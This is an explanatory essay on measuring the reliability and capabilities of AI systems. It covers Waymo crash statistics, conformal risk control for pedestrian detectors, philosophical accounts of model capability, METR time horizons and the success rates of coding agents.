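An independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over Waymo's roughly 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6, so the difference is very unlikely to be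 due to luck.

Separate figures for each city are less certain. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, partly because the Austin sample was small. Waymo's own charts leave out cities with too few miles for a statistical comparison, which avoids misleading figures but means readers can't yet tell from the charts whether the cars are safer there.

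For deaths, the total of 271.3 million miles has only just reached the size that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even one death would raise the distance needed from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same, but companies update their software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so developers cannot simply add the miles from before an update to those from after it.

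These results answer part of the objection, since a large fleet can demonstrate low rates of crashes and injuries. They do not solve the problem of getting evidence before release, because passengers and other road users took the risk while Waymo collected the miles.

### Choosing a setting that keeps errors below a target

The methods described so far test a model at a fixed setting. Conformal risk control instead uses labelled data to choose a setting that keeps errors below a target. Developers set aside n labelled cases from training, called the calibration set. For a pedestrian detector, they can lower the decision threshold until

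(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable miss rate. The added 1 treats the next pedestrian, whom nobody has seen yet, as a miss.

The basic guarantee applies to all cases together, so it may not hold within a particular group. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove a version for separate groups. If developers calibrate each group on its own cases, the expected loss in each group is at most that group's target. A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, such as 1 for a missed person and 0 otherwise.

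The proof has three main assumptions. First, the calibration cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are all random draws from one population. Second, the loss must have a known maximum. Third, a more cautious setting must never increase the loss. Misses satisfy the third assumption because lowering the decision threshold never makes a detector miss more people, but a total of misses and false alarms does not, because false alarms rise as misses fall.

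With a target of 1%, each group needs at least 99 calibration cases, or 3,960 for forty separate groups. If a group has fewer, the rule uses the most cautious setting, at which the detector reports a person in every image. Aldirawi and Guo prove that any fixed rule that offers the same guarantee and uses only the group's own data must also use that setting when a group has this few calibration cases and they show no errors. Using data from other groups may help, but it requires further assumptions.

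The method needs 99 cases instead of 299 because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, but a car maker has only one. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, a calibration set of 99 has about a 37% chance of producing a detector that misses more than 1% of people. Other calibration sets produce better detectors, which bring the average down to 1%. With 80 people and a target of 10%, the conformal rule accepts a setting with seven misses, while the 95% bound allows only three for a setting fixed in advance. The 95% bound is therefore more useful to a customer who buys one detector.

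When groups overlap, such as children and night, Aldirawi and Guo calibrate the original groups instead of dividing them further, and give two ways to combine the results. One keeps every answer that any group's rule allows. The other calibrates a single shared rule and uses the most cautious setting that any group needs. Both preserve the guarantee for each group, and neither was always more efficient in experiments that included scores for diabetic eye disease. The shared setting has an advantage for the car, because the software does not have to recognise an umbrella before selecting a decision threshold. But if the detector's scores for people with umbrellas are no higher than its scores for empty roads, the only safe setting will raise false alarms almost everywhere.

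Developers must name these groups in advance. *ReCIRC* (2026) gives a weaker bound that holds for every group definable from the model's input, including those nobody has thought of. It adds an error term to the target that grows as the group gets rarer. In one version, the term is divided by the square root of the group's share of cases, so it is ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of cases as for the whole population. The bound is therefore weakest for rare groups, which testers are also most likely to overlook.

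## General-purpose models, which come without a list of functions

Developers build a pedestrian detector for one purpose, so they and the customer can agree on a list of functions. A large language model learns from almost every kind of text, and its users ask it to translate contracts, write software or plan holidays. Nobody specified most of these uses in advance, so a model that can't do one of them has no missing function in the standard's sense. People still want to know whether the model can do it, which is a question about its capabilities.

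### Reliable success when a model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on philosophers' work on human abilities. They propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

To apply this, testers choose a set of questions and a rule for success. For addition, the questions might be pairs of two-digit numbers, and success would mean giving the right sum. The testers also choose the background conditions, such as the wording of the request and the settings that control how the model picks its next word. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions it tries.

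A model "tries" in this sense if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, even if the model has no intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by changing the question in two ways. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when testers replace 23 with 24, but not when they replace the plus sign with the word "plus". If a user tells the model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is right, but the model isn't adding, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. New questions can similarly expose a model that has memorised the answers to a published test.

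The condition about trying also explains refusals. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, since suitable prompts can still get it to comply. A tester who counted refusals as failures would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the capability.

However, the test for trying can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model adds correctly 80% of the time and otherwise makes a random slip. Testers ask each question in two wordings and discard the cases where the answers differ. If the slips are independent, both answers are right in 64% of cases, and two slips rarely produce the same wrong number. Nearly all the remaining answers are right, so the model seems almost perfect. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a very narrow range of attempts,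 but 64% of the questions is not a very narrow range. It would be safer to count slips as failed attempts and to discard an output only when there is evidence that the model was doing something else, such as refusing.

### One success in a hundred tries

Suppose a model solves a difficult problem once in a hundred tries. If all hundred were genuine attempts under the best available conditions, the model lacks the capability because it does not succeed reliably. If the other 99 outputs were refusals, the model succeeded on its only attempt, which is too little evidence for either conclusion. Harding and Sharadin also require reliability across a range of questions, so even a hundred successes on one problem would not show that the model can solve others like it.

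A single success may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word, or piece of a word, at random. It could produce any correct answer by accident, but hardly anyone would say it had the ability to do the task. Such accidents are very rare for long answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, UNIFORM would write a particular ten-piece answer once in 10⁵⁰ tries. A model that gets such an answer right once in a hundred tries must be using some relevant information, even if it is far from reliable.

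*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) allows for such cases by setting two bounds on a model's probability of solving a task. Below the lower bound, ε, success is practically impossible. At or above the upper bound, δ, the model solves the task reliably. Between the bounds, results vary widely. The definition allows δ to be any probability above 0, including 1, so someone still has to choose its value.

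A success rate of 1% can also be useful if a program can check the answers, as it can for some mathematical proofs. If the attempts are independent, 459 of them give a 99% chance of at least one success. The checker then picks out the right answer, so the model and checker together are reliable at a task that the model alone is not. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating elaborate software around a model as a change that creates a new model, so the combination could have a capability that the original model lacks.

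### Failing until the question is reworded

Harding and Sharadin compare a badly worded question to poor lighting. An expert may fail to recognise a forged vase in a dark room without losing the ability to recognise forgeries. Likewise, a model that fails with one wording and reliably succeeds with another has the capability, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. They therefore recommend comparing two models under the conditions that suit each best, even if the wordings differ.

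The new wording has to help with the task in general, without giving away the answer. Suppose a model is right half of the time, whatever the wording. A tester who tries seven wordings of each question will get at least one right answer on more than 99% of the questions, but only because the model had seven chances at each. To avoid mistaking this for skill at finding the right wording, the tester can choose the wording on one set of questions and test it on another.

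Sensitivity to wording is also a problem for the test of trying. If the model is wrong when asked for "23 + 34" but right when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34", an irrelevant change has altered its answer. Taken literally, the test then rules out the right answer as well as the wrong one. Harding and Sharadin present this version of the test as only one possibility, so testers could relax it and require only that the answer stay the same under most rewordings that real users would produce.

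### One success or success every time

Testers have to define "reliably" with a number, and their choice of number alone can determine how they judge a model. The following table assumes eight independent tries at the same task.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | Practically 0 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
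| 99% | Practically 100% | 92% |

A model that succeeds on 90% of tries will almost certainly do a task at least once in eight tries, but it will probably not succeed all eight times. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of tries.

The right requirement depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that a single success may be a concern when the capability is harmful, such as producing hate speech. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore look for any success, while a customer who wants to rely on a useful one should check how often the model fails.

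Comparing the two columns can also show how errors are distributed. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question gets the scores in the table. A second model that always succeeds on 90% of the questions and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it scores 90% in both columns because repeating a question never changes the result. The second model's failures look much more like missing functions, although, as with the five criteria for detectors, the pattern alone does not show what caused them.

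### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google used this comparison to study tasks that people find easy, testing 18 models on 544 questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

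| Requirement | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Family solved with up to four tries | 100% |
| Family solved consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

When allowed several attempts, these models had no missing capability in the test. When they had to succeed consistently, they failed about one family in seven on average. The two results differed by 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models and 80.1 for the worst, so a test that allowed retries would have made very different models look almost the same.

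The best models' errors also seem to cluster. Answering each of a family's four questions correctly four times takes 16 right answers. At 97% accuracy per answer and with independent errors, a model would manage this for 61% of families, far below the average of 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

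These figures probably overstate how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Some categories are also small. Causal reasoning has only two families, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 78% by the usual confidence bound.

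### Measuring capability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts tasks by how long they take people, which avoids the need to list functions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR times skilled people on each task and runs the model on the same tasks, about eight times each. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve has the form

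P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. For a hypothetical model with h = 12 hours and b = 1, the curve gives the following horizons.

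| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 minutes |

The same model can therefore do twelve-hour tasks or only seven-minute ones, depending on how often it has to succeed.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR had very few long tasks and that the best models were close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

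METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

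Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

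For a customer, the main limitation of a time horizon is that it describes tasks by length rather than by function. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours might succeed in half of its attempts at every twelve-hour task, or always succeed at one kind and always fail at another. The original tasks also covered only software and research, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) acknowledges as an important limitation. A customer with a particular job needs a success rate for that kind of work.

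### Success rates by type of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives such rates for the coding agents (models that can write and run programs on their own) that its researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between 1 August and 18 October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems without human help, and an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users, also without human help.

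These look like two functions with different error rates, and only the first would meet a 75% threshold. But a lower success rate can be acceptable if failures do little harm. One success in four may save a programmer hours if a piece of serving code takes a minute to test, whereas an agent that overlooks a fault in a training run may waste weeks of the company's computing. A threshold for monitoring should also separate overlooked faults from false alarms, which a single success rate doesn't do.

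The rates also depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. For work that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned. An agent that completes 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones would succeed about 23% of the time if 16% of its tasks were easy, and 46% of the time if 45% were easy. The rate can therefore rise without the agent improving. It can also understate an improvement, because researchers may give a better agent harder work.

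*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with METR's measure. Extrapolating from other benchmark scores, Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. This is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's own work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models.

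Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. That may be partly right, since METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, while everyday research often has neither. But the two measures count different things. If more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect agent couldn't reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections. Settling the matter would require giving skilled people the same assignments and recording how often they fail.

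### When users decide what the functions are

Developers can't set a threshold for a use they haven't thought of, and users of general-purpose models keep finding new uses. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that more than a quarter of what business staff did with its coding agent, Codex, was engineering or coding. A list of functions based on job titles would have left out this work.

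One solution is to base the list on how people use the models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts about simple errors and eventually identified 23 separate abilities. Both lists have gaps. OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, perhaps because they expected poor results, so tests weighted by use would hardly cover it. People tend to post about failures that they notice and find funny.

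Developers also have to group the failures they collect. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more slices of similar cases. A single failure does not show that a capability is weak, because the question may have been ambiguous or the testing program may have parsed the answer incorrectly. A user's complaint is therefore a reason to test similar cases, and only those tests can show whether a function falls below a threshold.

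Tests of known functions may provide some evidence about unlisted ones. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes an experiment with 100 versions of a language model trained to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews. All had similar accuracy on the original kind of data. Tests of eight specific capabilities helped to predict which versions would do well in new domains, although a version that was better at one capability sometimes did worse elsewhere. The experiment covered a single task, so it is only weak evidence that tests of translation and coding, say, could predict how well a model plans a holiday.

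Thresholds work much better when an organisation adopts a general model for a particular job. An insurer that uses one to sort letters from customers can list the types of letter, fix the wording of the instructions and choose a maximum error rate for each type. Testing the model against these limits measures what Harding and Sharadin call a "deployment-specific" ability, which can differ from what the model can do in general. For example, if a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer, the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks that ability in the filtered product. The insurer's tests can also be small. By the formula for error-free tests, if the model sorts 29 randomly chosen letters of one type without a mistake, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate for that type is below 10%.

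A person who asks for something only once can't run such a test. At best, the developer's success rate for a similar category gives a rough idea of what to expect. Much then depends on whether the person can recognise a bad answer. Harding and Sharadin point out that people may be able to do something with a model that the model can't do alone, but they leave the connection between the two abilities to another paper.

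For example, suppose a model has a 90% success rate both at writing short programs and at answering questions about drug doses. A programmer can request eight versions of a program, run them all and keep one that works, and at least one almost always will. A patient who asks about eight different drugs and can't check the answers has only a 43% chance of getting eight correct doses, as the table for eight tries shows. Developers could help both users by publishing two figures for each common type of task, the chance of at least one success in several tries and the chance of success every time. The programmer could then apply a threshold to the first figure, and the patient could apply one to the second.
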